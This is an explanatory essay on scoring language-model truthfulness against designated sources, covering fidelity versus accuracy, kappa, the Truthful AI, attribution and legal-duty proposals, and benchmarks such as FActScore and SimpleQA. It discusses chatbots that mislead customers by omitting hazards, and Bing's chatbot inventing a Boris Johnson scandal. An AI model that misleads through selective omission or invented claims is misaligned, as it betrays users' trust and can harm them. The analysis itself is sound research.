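# Who chooses the reference facts when an AI model's truthfulness is measured against designated sources

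## What it means to score truthfulness against chosen sources

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, usually in reply to a question or an instruction. Many of the sentences it writes are factual claims, for example that a medicine has a certain side effect or that a law passed in a certain year. People who build, buy or regulate these models want to know what share of these claims is true. Nobody can look this up directly, because no complete record of true claims exists.

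A common substitute is to choose some sources, compare the model's statements with them, and report how often the two match. The sources may be an encyclopedia, a collection of fact-checkers' verdicts, official publications, or a list of questions with one correct answer each. The sources or answers used for scoring are called the *reference set*, and the person or institution that chooses them is the *designating body*. Several authors have proposed measures of this kind as a standard for AI models.

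### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is the share of a model's checked statements that agree with the reference set. *Accuracy* is the share of its statements that are true, whatever the reference set contains.

In a hypothetical case, a town opened its bridge in 1932, but the regional encyclopedia used as the reference set gives 1931 because of a printing error. A model that writes 1931 is faithful to the encyclopedia but wrong, and one that correctly writes 1932 loses a point for being unfaithful.

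Research on automatic summaries already distinguishes between agreeing with a source and being true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to compare one-sentence summaries with 500 BBC articles. They called any part of a summary that the article did not support a hallucination, and used "factual hallucinations" for correct information that the article did not contain. One model, for instance, correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. More than 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong, but that share could be lower with a better model or a less accurate source. *FaithBench* (2024), a later test of summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" would then count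 as a hallucination even though it is true.

Researchers have not always distinguished fidelity to a source from factual accuracy. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes the confusion to different meanings of "fact". Some authors mean knowledge of the world, while others mean the source document, which makes fidelity and accuracy the same by definition. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) treat truthfulness as faithfulness to a collection of true knowledge about the world. Since nobody has that collection, they measure how well a model's answers match those of trusted publishers on controversial claims, while acknowledging that these publishers also make mistakes.

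### How far apart the two numbers can be

Suppose a reference set labels 100 claims as true or false, and 95 of the labels are correct. A model agrees with 90 of the labels. Its accuracy is then between 85% and 95%.

The gap comes from the five claims on which the sources are wrong. Each claim has only two possible answers, so a model is right when it disagrees with a wrong source and wrong when it agrees with one. If the model rejects all five errors, its 90 agreements are all correct, and the five rejections bring its total to 95. If it repeats all five, only 85 of its 90 agreements are correct and its ten disagreements are all wrong, so its total is 85. Each source error that the model repeats instead of rejecting lowers its total by two.

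The general rule follows from the same count. Let *a* be the accuracy of the sources, *f* the fidelity of the model, and *x* the share of claims on which the sources are wrong and the model agrees with them. The model is right in two situations: it agrees with a correct source (a share of *f* − *x*), or it disagrees with a wrong one (1 − *a* − *x*). Its accuracy is therefore 1 + *f* − *a* − 2*x*. The share *x* cannot be larger than 1 − *a*, the sources' total error, and this sets the lower limit. It cannot be smaller than zero, or than *f* − *a* where the model agrees with the sources more often than they are right, and this sets the upper limit:

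*a* + *f* − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*a* − *f*|

The limits also apply to questions with more than two possible answers, although on those questions a model can reject a source's wrong answer and still give a wrong answer itself.

Narrowing this range requires knowing how the program's errors overlap with those in the reference labels. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) describe reference labels that are right 90% of the time and a program that matches them 90% of the time. The program's true accuracy could be 80%, 100% or something in between. In *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) assume that the program's errors are independent of the labeller's. On that assumption, the example of 95 and 90 yields a single figure, about 94. Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption generally unsafe. It looks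 especially weak for a language model that learned from the same encyclopedia or news articles that a designating body later picks as its reference set, since the model has probably learned some of the same errors.

Regulators of medical tests have dealt with the same problem, because they often compare a new test with an older one that is itself imperfect. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), written for manufacturers, gives an example with 220 people. The older test is right about 205 of them, and the new test agrees with it on 211. From those figures alone, the new test could be right about as few as 196 people or as many as 214. The full table shows that it is right about 212, because the two tests share only seven errors. The new test is therefore more accurate than the one it was compared with,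 but the agreement score alone could not have shown this. For such comparisons, the FDA recommends reporting "agreement" and avoiding the usual terms for correctness.

Ranking models by fidelity can also put a less accurate model first, because a model that matches the sources perfectly is only as accurate as they are. In the example with 100 claims, a model that copies every source error has a fidelity of 100 and an accuracy of 95, while a model that never errs has a fidelity of 95. To measure *a*, the accuracy of its own sources, a designating body has to check them against something else, which someone must also choose.

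### The decisions behind a score

Anyone who builds such a measure has to decide:

- which sources count
- which claims to check
- what scale to use, and where to put the cutoff between true and false
- whether a source supports a given statement
- what to do when sources conflict or contain no answer
- when to revise the set.

The same six points serve to examine each of the cases that follow.

Choosing a reference requires judgment, even in medicine. According to the FDA, "opinion and practice" in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine which method counts as the best available. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which measures whether language models can tell good sources from bad, describes a source's trustworthiness as subjective and dependent on context. It then sets three categories of its own, with encyclopedias and respected news organizations at the top. Bashlovkina and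 colleagues left part of the decision to the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checkers, by accepting only publishers it had verified as signatories of its code of principles.

That team's dataset, FactCheckQA, also shows how much the choice of claims and rating scale can exclude. Fact-checkers had already chosen which claims to review. The researchers then removed claims about videos and images, claims phrased as questions, and claims with unclear pronouns, which left 20,871. Fact-checkers word their verdicts freely, so the team sorted them by rule. A verdict containing the word "false" or "scam" was labelled "false", for example. This gave 12,515 false claims and 1,710 true ones. The main test leaves out the other 6,646, almost a third, which fitted neither label. They include mixtures of true and false, satire, and claims that had once been true.

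Deciding whether a source supports a statement requires a rule for doubtful cases. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people and models judge summaries, includes an instruction to accept a sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially implies every claim in it, and "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". An evaluator with the opposite default would give the same text a higher score. Often the evaluator is itself a language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that such a judge's errors generally bias the reported score, and offers a correction based on a sample that people have also labelled. The correction depends on the accuracy of those labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels shows how often it agrees with the annotator, not how often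 it is correct.

A reference set can hide disagreements between its sources. Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *Same Output, Different Gold*, examined a benchmark in six languages for finding personal information, such as names and phone numbers, in customer-service texts. Two annotators had marked each text. When they disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the production process kept the first annotator's version in 98.7% of cases, a rule that no released description mentioned. An expert had independently re-marked a sample of 2,628 texts, so the team could score each annotator's work against two defensible references. Switching references changed one annotator's score by 4.95 points on a 100-point scale and the other's by 2.00. The largest change in a single language was 7.55 points, in Hindi. The study scored work done by people, and the size of the effect for AI models remains unmeasured.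 Where a question has no single right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring against one rater at a time and averaging the scores instead of merging the raters' labels.

Revising the reference facts matters because facts change and errors persist. Bashlovkina and colleagues note that the sentence "Both female Prime Ministers have been Conservatives" was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 and false by 2023, so their test gives the model a date and a country with each claim. Few benchmarks are regularly maintained. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes labels that stay unchanged after release and pass into later benchmarks with their errors, including items with no single defensible answer.

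### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of claims that the reference set addresses. Fidelity is measured only on those claims, so the two figures should be reported together.

Suppose a model makes 200 statements. The reference set contains an answer for 120 of them, and the model agrees with 108 of those answers. Fidelity is 90% and coverage is 60%. Even if every source is correct, the model's accuracy over all 200 statements could range from 54%, if the 80 unchecked statements are all false, to 94%, if they are all true.

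A designating body can also raise scores without any change in the model, by dropping subjects from the reference set on which the model does badly or for which sources are hard to find. The FDA warns against the equivalent practice in medicine. It advises manufacturers not to discard unclear results, and to state how many they tested and how many they omitted. They can, for example, calculate the results twice, counting the unclear ones first as positive and then as negative. FactCheckQA's 6,646 unsorted claims are a related problem. The fact-checkers reached verdicts on them, so the reference set covers them, but those verdicts don't fit a yes-or-no scale.

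### Kappa

If two competent bodies would nearly always reach the same verdicts, it matters little which one chooses the sources. Researchers estimate this kind of agreement by having two raters score the same items and counting how often their ratings match.

Raw agreement can mislead because two raters who guess will still match some of the time. When most items belong in one category, they will match most of the time just by choosing that category.

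*Kappa* subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who each sort 20 fetal heart-rate traces into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. The first calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the second 45%, so they would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Statisticians define chance agreement in several ways, but in this example the results all fall between 0.68 and 0.70. With more than two raters, they usually average kappa over all pairs.

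The correction can reverse a ranking. In FactCheckQA's yes-or-no portion, a program that answered "false" to everything would match the fact-checkers on 88% of claims but have a kappa of zero. Bashlovkina and colleagues tested three sizes of PaLM-2, a Google model of 2023. The smallest rejected 96% of the false claims but accepted only 5% of the true ones, for a raw agreement of about 85%. The largest did far better on the true claims but somewhat worse on the false ones, for a raw agreement of about 78%. The team avoided this problem with a different correction, averaging the success rates on true and on false claims. The largest model then scores 80% and the smallest 51%, where random guessing would score about 50%.

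Kappa is also hard to interpret when nearly all items fall in one category. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a checklist to extracts from medical records. On one checklist item they agreed 97% of the time, yet kappa was 0.027, because the ratings were so uneven that chance alone would have produced almost the same agreement. A kappa near zero can therefore mean either that the raters were guessing or that nearly all the items belonged in one category.

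## The proposals: truthfulness standards, attribution tests and a legal duty

Anyone who wants AI systems to be truthful has to decide who judges their statements, and against what. Three proposals published between 2021 and 2024 handle this differently. One would create institutions to judge whether AI statements are true. Another checks only whether a given source supports a statement. The third would place a legal duty on companies that provide large language models.

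### A standard against negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. The standard refers to likelihood because judges often cannot be certain what is false, and to feasibility because a system may lack information or the technology of the time may not be good enough to spot the error. The acceptable level of risk depends on the subject, and the standard can become stricter as AI improves.

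The team preferred this standard to two alternatives. A ban on harmful falsehoods would require someone to trace the consequences of each statement, which is slow and expensive. An honesty standard, under which a system states only what it believes, would require a way to read the system's beliefs. A developer could also get around it by building a system that believes whatever falsehood is useful. Judging the statement itself avoids these problems, but someone then has to establish whether it is true.

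Evans and colleagues call this step the "ground truth process". The evaluators could be a small group of experts, a decentralised group such as Wikipedia's editors or the traders in a prediction market (where people bet on what will happen), or AI systems, perhaps working with people. In one version, the evaluators score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. Benchmark AI systems, trained to predict the evaluators' scores, then score the same statement. The statement counts as a negligent falsehood only if both scores fall below a threshold.

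Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the evaluators give a statement 0.1, so it is probably false. If the benchmark systems give it 0.2, the AI system that made the statement should have detected this. If they give it 0.8, nobody could expect an AI system of the time to detect it.

Systems would be judged both before and after release. Before release, a certifier would test the whole system to estimate how often it produces negligent falsehoods and to find the worst ones. If a system produces a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, the certifier would need thousands of inputs just to estimate the rate, and would have to automate part of the work. The certifier would also need full access to the system and a guarantee that the developer will release the same version.

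After release, an adjudicator would rule on statements that people report, using a record of each statement and its context. A cheap automated check could handle most reports, and expert panels or juries could decide the difficult ones. Governments could make the standard compulsory, or companies could adopt it voluntarily, for example by requiring it for entry to an app store.

Evaluators will not be able to settle every question. Evans and colleagues give the example of how minimum wage laws affect unemployment, on which informed people disagree. They suggest treating a confident answer in either direction as negligent and allowing a cautious answer that mentions the disagreement. Evaluators can also be wrong about questions that seem settled, so a system could say that the Earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees.

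#### How far the proposal goes towards naming sources

Evans and colleagues come closest to naming sources when they discuss how to build truthful systems. They suggest giving more weight in training to textbooks, academic papers, legal texts and discussions by scientists. They also consider systems that look facts up in reliable sources, and note that this "shifts much of the problem of truthfulness to the construction of reliable sources". In a footnote, they suggest that AI systems and evaluators could both treat a central prediction market as a trusted source.

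The evaluators weigh evidence case by case, with no list of works to settle whether a statement is true. The proposal leaves open which sources would count as reliable and who would choose them.

Adjudicators might still need an informal reference set. Under the proposal, a system that repeats an error from an outside source is not negligent if there were good reasons to believe that source. To apply this rule, adjudicators would have to judge which sources are credible.

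#### Political capture

Evans and colleagues compare the worst outcome to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They say a political group might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, who then make biased rulings. The bias could last a long time, because later judges might follow those rulings as precedent or rely on AI systems that the same institution had approved.

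Their safeguards are to put evidence ahead of precedent, reopen rulings when the evidence changes, and let AI systems disagree openly with the official judgment. They would treat a ban on expressing an opinion, even with careful qualifications, as a warning sign. They also consider dividing the work among several institutions so that no single one controls what counts as true. However, having more institutions makes it more likely that someone will capture at least one. A decentralised body might be harder to capture because its members are scattered and difficult to identify.

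### Attribution to identified sources

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) propose a narrower test, Attributable to Identified Sources, in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A model's statement *s* passes if an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source supplied with the statement.

For example, suppose a model's output includes the statement that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source does not mention his age, but it gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. The statement passes because a reader can work out his age from those dates.

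An annotator follows these steps:

1. Read the model's output, with any earlier conversation but without the source, and decide whether all of it is understandable. If it is unclear who "he" refers to, for instance, the output goes no further.
2. Read the source and decide whether it supports all of the information in the output. To check, put "according to the news article" in front of the output and ask whether the result is accurate.
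3. Reject the output if any detail lacks support, or if it misrepresents the source through misleading wording or missing context.

Annotators can also flag items they cannot judge, such as those with a source only an expert would understand. Five people rate each output and the majority decides. The source stays hidden during the first step because annotators might otherwise use it to fill gaps in an unclear output.

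Rashkin and colleagues treat the source as given, without testing whether it is right, and deliberately avoid absolute judgments about factuality. They argue that assessing whether a statement is factual would also require a separate measure of source quality. Their test therefore measures fidelity to whatever reference set someone supplies, and a designating body would still have to choose that set.

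Among the understandable outputs, a program that copied sentences from news articles passed 99% of the time. Highlights that journalists had written for such articles passed only 54% of the time, though a highlight that failed could still be true.

Even this narrower question can require outside knowledge. In another of the team's examples, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a model gives the total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy as 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the annotator has to know that the three films make up the trilogy.

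### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) is mainly about errors that only an expert would notice. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that appear authoritative but contain factual errors, omit context or uncertainty, cite sources wrongly, or present only one school of thought. They argue that such answers do little immediate damage but gradually weaken science, education and shared knowledge.

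In one of their examples, from December 2023, a user asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot why former UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson had faced indictment, though he never had. The chatbot invented a political scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump. An annotator using the attribution test would have rejected that answer despite the link.

The researchers looked for an existing duty in European Union law and found only limited ones, mostly for particular professions, sectors or public institutions. The most promising precedent was a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice against Google, whose autocomplete had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" alongside a businessman's name without any factual basis. The suggestions came from other users' searches, but the court reasoned that people expect a suggestion to have some real connection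 to the name.

That ruling required Google to act only after someone reported a problem, and it concerned one person's reputation. Careless speech often doesn't damage anyone's reputation, so Wachter and colleagues propose a new duty for providers of language models.

#### What "ground truth" means

Wachter and colleagues use "ground truth" in two ways. When they describe how companies develop language models, they mean the training data. They object to treating agreement with that data as truth, because a model trained to predict text tends to repeat whatever people write most often.

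The proposed duty would require providers to align their models with ground truth. The researchers' account of truth is procedural, which means it concerns how people investigate, debate and justify claims. They do not use "ground truth" to mean a fixed body of facts, and they doubt that anyone could compile one that was exhaustive and widely accepted.

This is why they want open, democratic processes. They argue that no single public or private entity should be the "sole arbiter of truth". Providers would have to use diverse sources, report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models, and consult local people on contentious topics. The public would also take part in decisions about retraining models and restricting their answers. Otherwise, a few companies would privately control what their models present as true.

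This duty would be difficult to turn into a score. If historians disagree about the cause of a war, a model that explains both views would satisfy the duty but might fail a test whose answer key lists only one cause. Someone would also have to decide which views to include and whom to consult. Wachter and colleagues accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether a particular answer is careless speech.

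### The case for measuring fidelity

None of the three proposals defines truth as agreement with a fixed list of sources, although some benchmark designers and governments have moved toward that definition. There are still good practical reasons to measure such agreement.

People can check attribution. In the study by Rashkin and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 88% to 92% of the time on whether a source supported an output. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.79. The annotators had no background in linguistics, but the researchers had trained them for the task.

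The annotators agreed less with two of the researchers, who rated a small sample as experts, with an alpha of 0.61 for news summaries and 0.54 for answers in a conversation. Many of these disagreements came from vague wording, which the experts judged more strictly. For instance, one answer referred to John Adams, but the supporting sentence in the source used only the surname. Checking fidelity still requires judgment, but the annotators had a text to check against and a shared instruction for reading it.

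Checking is also fairly quick. By the end of the study, annotators needed an average of 73 seconds for a conversational answer and 264 seconds for a news summary. With five annotators, an answer takes about 6 minutes of work and a summary about 22. Establishing independently whether a claim is true might take an expert days, or require an experiment. Language models can reduce the work further, although their mistakes as judges can bias the score. These figures don't include the time needed to choose good sources and keep them up to date.

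The best argument for a reference set is probably that it makes the choice of sources explicit. Every measure of truthfulness relies on somebody's judgment. When companies train models on the preferences of hired raters, that judgment is hard to inspect. Wachter and colleagues describe this work as often opaque and secretive, and note that users rarely know how it has affected a model's truthfulness.

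If the reference set is published, a critic can identify a source that is wrong and ask the body that chose it for a correction. This advantage disappears if the body keeps its list secret or does not explain what it left out.

### Does the measure enforce consensus?

One objection is that the standard measures agreement with what a society accepts rather than truth. If a 16th-century society had scored language models against its best medical books, the model with the highest score would have recommended leeches for a fever.

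The objection is right about fidelity, since a model could score 100% on it while giving patients harmful advice. The standard Evans and colleagues propose might not prevent this either, because it does not count a statement as negligent if all the information available at the time supported it.

In reply, they would allow a model to dissent. It could suggest that leeches do not work, as long as it added that nearly all physicians disagreed. Evaluators would consider the evidence and treat many of their rulings as provisional. A simple fidelity score would instead mark the dissenting answer as wrong, so a developer who wanted a high score would have a reason to train the model not to give it.

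The attribution test suggests another reply. "According to the medical books of 1550, leeches cure a fever" can be a true statement about the books even though leeches do not cure fevers. Similarly, a fidelity score that names its sources and their date measures only agreement with those sources, and it becomes misleading when someone reports it as accuracy. This is a good reason to label the score correctly, but a correct label does not help a patient who wants to know what works.

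Without AI, the patient would probably have received the same advice from a physician. The greater danger is that doctors and researchers would rely on models that could not contradict the books, which would delay the discovery that leeches do not work. The seriousness of this danger depends on how the designating body treats dissent and how readily it revises its sources.

Ordinary language models also follow a consensus, that of their training text. Wachter and colleagues, citing *Truth Machines* (2023) by Munn, Magee and Arora, criticise developers for reducing a complex concept of truth to accuracy against training data. Scoring a model against a chosen reference set allows the designating body to choose better texts, but it does not fully answer this criticism because it still reduces truth to a match with a text.

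A reference set can challenge a popular consensus as well as enforce an official one. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that people typically use 10% of their brains and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Both are popular beliefs that a good encyclopedia would correct.

Several designating bodies could each publish their own reference set, so users could see how closely a model follows each one. This would expose disagreements that a single score hides. It could also encourage political or religious groups to use only the AI systems their own institutions approve.

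Even if cautious dissent is allowed, someone must still decide which questions are settled enough for a confident answer. Evans and colleagues say these are mainly questions on which the vast majority of people who investigate thoroughly agree. But in a political dispute, the two sides may disagree about whether a real controversy exists and whose investigation was thorough. If they do, the designating body has to choose the investigators instead of the sources.

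### Misleading people without false statements

A model can mislead people even if every statement it makes agrees with the reference set.

For example, a customer asks a shop's chatbot about the risks of a heater. The manual lists two minor problems and a fire hazard. The chatbot correctly describes the minor problems but omits the fire hazard, so the customer concludes that the heater is safe. An evaluator who checks each of the chatbot's statements against the manual would score its fidelity at 100%.

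Critics of truthfulness standards worry that if a company profits when its chatbot misleads customers, penalising false statements may only train the chatbot to mislead them through omissions and hints. A certificate of truthfulness could make this worse by encouraging customers to trust the chatbot.

Evans and colleagues chose a narrow standard because they consider a general ban on misleading people too vague to apply fairly. Their remedy for misleading answers is to ask follow-up questions, which they call "truthfulness amplification". A customer could ask whether an independent auditor would consider an answer misleading. If so, a truthful system would have to say yes, and a refusal to answer would look suspicious.

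This works only if someone asks. Many customers will not, and a system with detailed information about its users may be able to predict which customers will ask. Professional testers could ask such questions systematically before release, but they cannot reproduce every conversation.

The other two proposals deal with omissions more directly. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to reject an output that misrepresents its source by leaving out important context, which should cover the heater. Wachter and colleagues include incomplete answers in their definition of careless speech. Both proposals require the evaluator to decide which omissions matter, so two evaluators are more likely to disagree on the score.

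Evans and colleagues would make penalties rise sharply with how far a falsehood is from the truth, because harm is expensive to trace. A company could then be penalized more for an absurd error that deceives nobody than for a subtle one that earns it millions. Evans and colleagues accept that later standards might take harm into account.

A plain fidelity score has a similar weakness, since a wrong drug dose counts the same as a wrong release date for a film. The designating body could give some claims more weight, but it would then have to justify the weights as well as the sources.

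### Who would control the judges?

Some critics think political capture is likely and that safeguards such as those in *Truthful AI* would not be enough to prevent it. Control over what AI systems may present as true would be valuable to governments and companies, so powerful groups would compete for it. Even independent judges might hesitate to approve a true statement that most of the public found offensive. If they protected a popular falsehood instead, AI systems required to stay consistent would have to repeat other falsehoods that supported it.

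The critics are also less confident about decentralised bodies. People already accuse Wikipedia of political bias, and prediction markets work best when the outcome is soon known, as in an election. They are much less useful for explaining why one group earns less than another.

A reasonable reply is that capture is a matter of degree. Many questions people ask AI systems are about subjects such as chemistry, software or local services, and a moderately biased institution could still judge most of those answers correctly. On this view, institutions should be compared by the share of answers they misjudge because of bias.

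That comparison requires an independent record of the right answers, which is hardest to find for disputed political questions. Without one, researchers can still measure how often competent judges disagree about the same claim.

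## Benchmarks that use a corpus or an answer key as the truth

AI companies and universities already score models against references they chose themselves, using benchmarks, which are standard tests that developers run on each new model. The references may be an encyclopedia, a document supplied with each question, an answer key, or whatever pages a web search returns. The team that builds a benchmark normally picks its references, and so acts as the designating body. Other researchers have since checked several of these reference sets and found wrong answers, contradictions and questions with no clear answer.

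### FActScore: looking up single facts in Wikipedia

Long answers usually mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text tells a developer little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed scoring each piece of information separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model for a biography of someone who has a Wikipedia page.
2. Split the biography into "atomic facts", which are short statements with one piece of information each.
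3. Look up each fact in the English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the person.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts, then average the result over all the biographies the model agreed to write.

Suppose a model writes that the (fictional) Ana Ruiz was a Chilean botanist, born in 1901, who published a memoir. That sentence makes four claims. Wikipedia confirms her nationality and profession, but gives her year of birth as 1903 and does not mention a memoir. The score is two out of four, or 50%.

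If Ruiz did write a memoir and 1903 is correct, three of the four facts are true, so the model's accuracy is 75%. FActScore does not distinguish between a fact that Wikipedia contradicts and one that it omits. A measure that did would give a coverage of 75%, because Wikipedia addresses three of the four facts, and a fidelity of 67%, because it supports two of those three.

Wikipedia does omit some true facts. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that ChatGPT had made and Wikipedia did not support, then searched the rest of the web for them. Three were true. One was that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. If a tenth of all ChatGPT's unsupported claims were true, counting them as correct would raise its score by about three points. However, 30 claims are too few to give a reliable rate, and Wikipedia probably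 omits less about famous people.

The researchers argue that truthfulness should depend on a source that "end users consider to be trustworthy", but they chose Wikipedia themselves, because it covers many people and is reasonably consistent. Wikipedia's volunteer editors decide which publications its articles may rely on.

The method assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps all three assumptions. The first mostly held for biographies. When two annotators checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model. About 70% of their disagreements concerned debatable facts. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer called him an inventor, but he commercialised the metal detector and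 did not invent it.

In 2023, ChatGPT scored 58% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, scored 71%. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so the team also automated the checking and used it to score 12 models. All of them scored well below human-written biographies, but those biographies had an advantage because they came from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the test used Wikipedia as its reference.

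### FACTS Grounding: a document supplied with each question

Google's FACTS Grounding uses a different document for every question. Hired raters took documents from the web and wrote a request about each one, asking, for example, for a summary or a comparison (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The 1,719 tasks cover subjects including finance, medicine and law. The longest documents run to 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words.

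Each task requires the model to use only the document, even if the text conflicts with the model's own knowledge. A model that corrects a mistake in the document therefore loses the point. The team removed unreadable documents and tasks that needed expert knowledge, but its selection rules did not require the documents to be accurate.

Language models judge the answers. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support, so an answer with 19 supported claims and one unsupported claim fails, though it would score 95% under FActScore. The judges also reject answers that avoid the request, such as "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue."

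The choice of judge affects the score. On the public half of the test, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 69% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview, while GPT-4o accepted 50% of the same answers. Judges also rated their own model's answers about three points higher on average. The team therefore averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that people also judged, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. People accepted about 79% of those answers, so a judge that accepted everything would have matched them more often than either model did. The published figures imply a low kappa for both, about 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.32 for GPT-5. The team chose its judges by a measure that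 gives equal weight to accepted and rejected answers, so a judge that accepted everything would not have been chosen.

With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 74%. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69%. The best score under the old judges was 84%, but because the judges changed, the scores don't show whether models got better or worse.

### SimpleQA: one short answer per question

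OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's AI trainers, people paid to write and label data, produced the answer key. One trainer wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second trainer answered it without seeing the first answer. The question stayed in only if the two answers matched and the trainers had used at least two different websites between them. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

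This rule works well for award winners and dates, but it gives the answer key authority by excluding any subject on which two careful people would disagree.

OpenAI then asked a third trainer to answer 1,000 of the questions, and an automated grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team reviewed all 56:

- 15 were correct, and the grader had made a mistake
- 7 were incomplete
- 6 contradicted the source that the third trainer had cited
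- 28 exposed a problem with the question or the answer key.

OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty. Some questions were ambiguous or had two correct answers. For others, reputable sources disagreed. For instance, History.com and Wikipedia gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve.

A model can also decline to answer, so the headline score is the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions it gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. A model that answers everything and is right 30% of the time scores 30. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts, but on only 19% of all questions, scores about the same. Wei and colleagues note that this score still rewards some guessing. As an alternative, they suggest deducting points for wrong answers, though someone has to choose the size of the deduction.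 If a correct answer earned one point and an error lost nine, a model would need to be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero.

### What SimpleQA Verified corrected

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google revised OpenAI's benchmark and reduced it to 1,000 questions. They made the decisions themselves, with help from several language models.

| Step | Questions left |
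|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models tested could answer | 1,000 |

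The original had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. These probably exist because one trainer had found an easy way to write questions. A model that knew those dates would have gained almost three points.

Haas and colleagues at Google removed 145 questions, about 12% of those they checked, because the sources conflicted or the answer was unclear. They also corrected some answers and links. The 12% is much higher than OpenAI's estimate of 3%, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI took a random sample, while Haas's team had already favoured questions that three leading models got wrong, and a model may appear to fail because the answer key is wrong.

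A larger group of 809 questions was removed because their source pages belonged to publishers that had used a standard website setting to limit how Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could use their content. These publishers therefore influenced which facts the benchmark covers, although none of them helped design it.

The team also changed how close a numerical answer must be to count as correct. The original answer key gave 2,111,578 as the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the old grader marked a model wrong for answering 2,111,532. The new key accepts anything within about 5% of the original figure. The range is narrower for smaller quantities, and small counts must match exactly. Adding these ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4, with no change to the model or the questions.

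Average scores on the final version were about the same as on the original because the team had removed easy questions as well as faulty ones. But GPT-4o lost 3.5 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. GPT-4o was one of the three models the team used to identify difficult questions, which probably explains part of its loss.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in September 2025, at 55.6, followed by GPT-5 at 52.3. Google's model also led on OpenAI's original version, so the revision did not create its lead. Models that could search the web scored almost 100%. The benchmark therefore tests what a model remembers, not how accurate it will be with a search engine.

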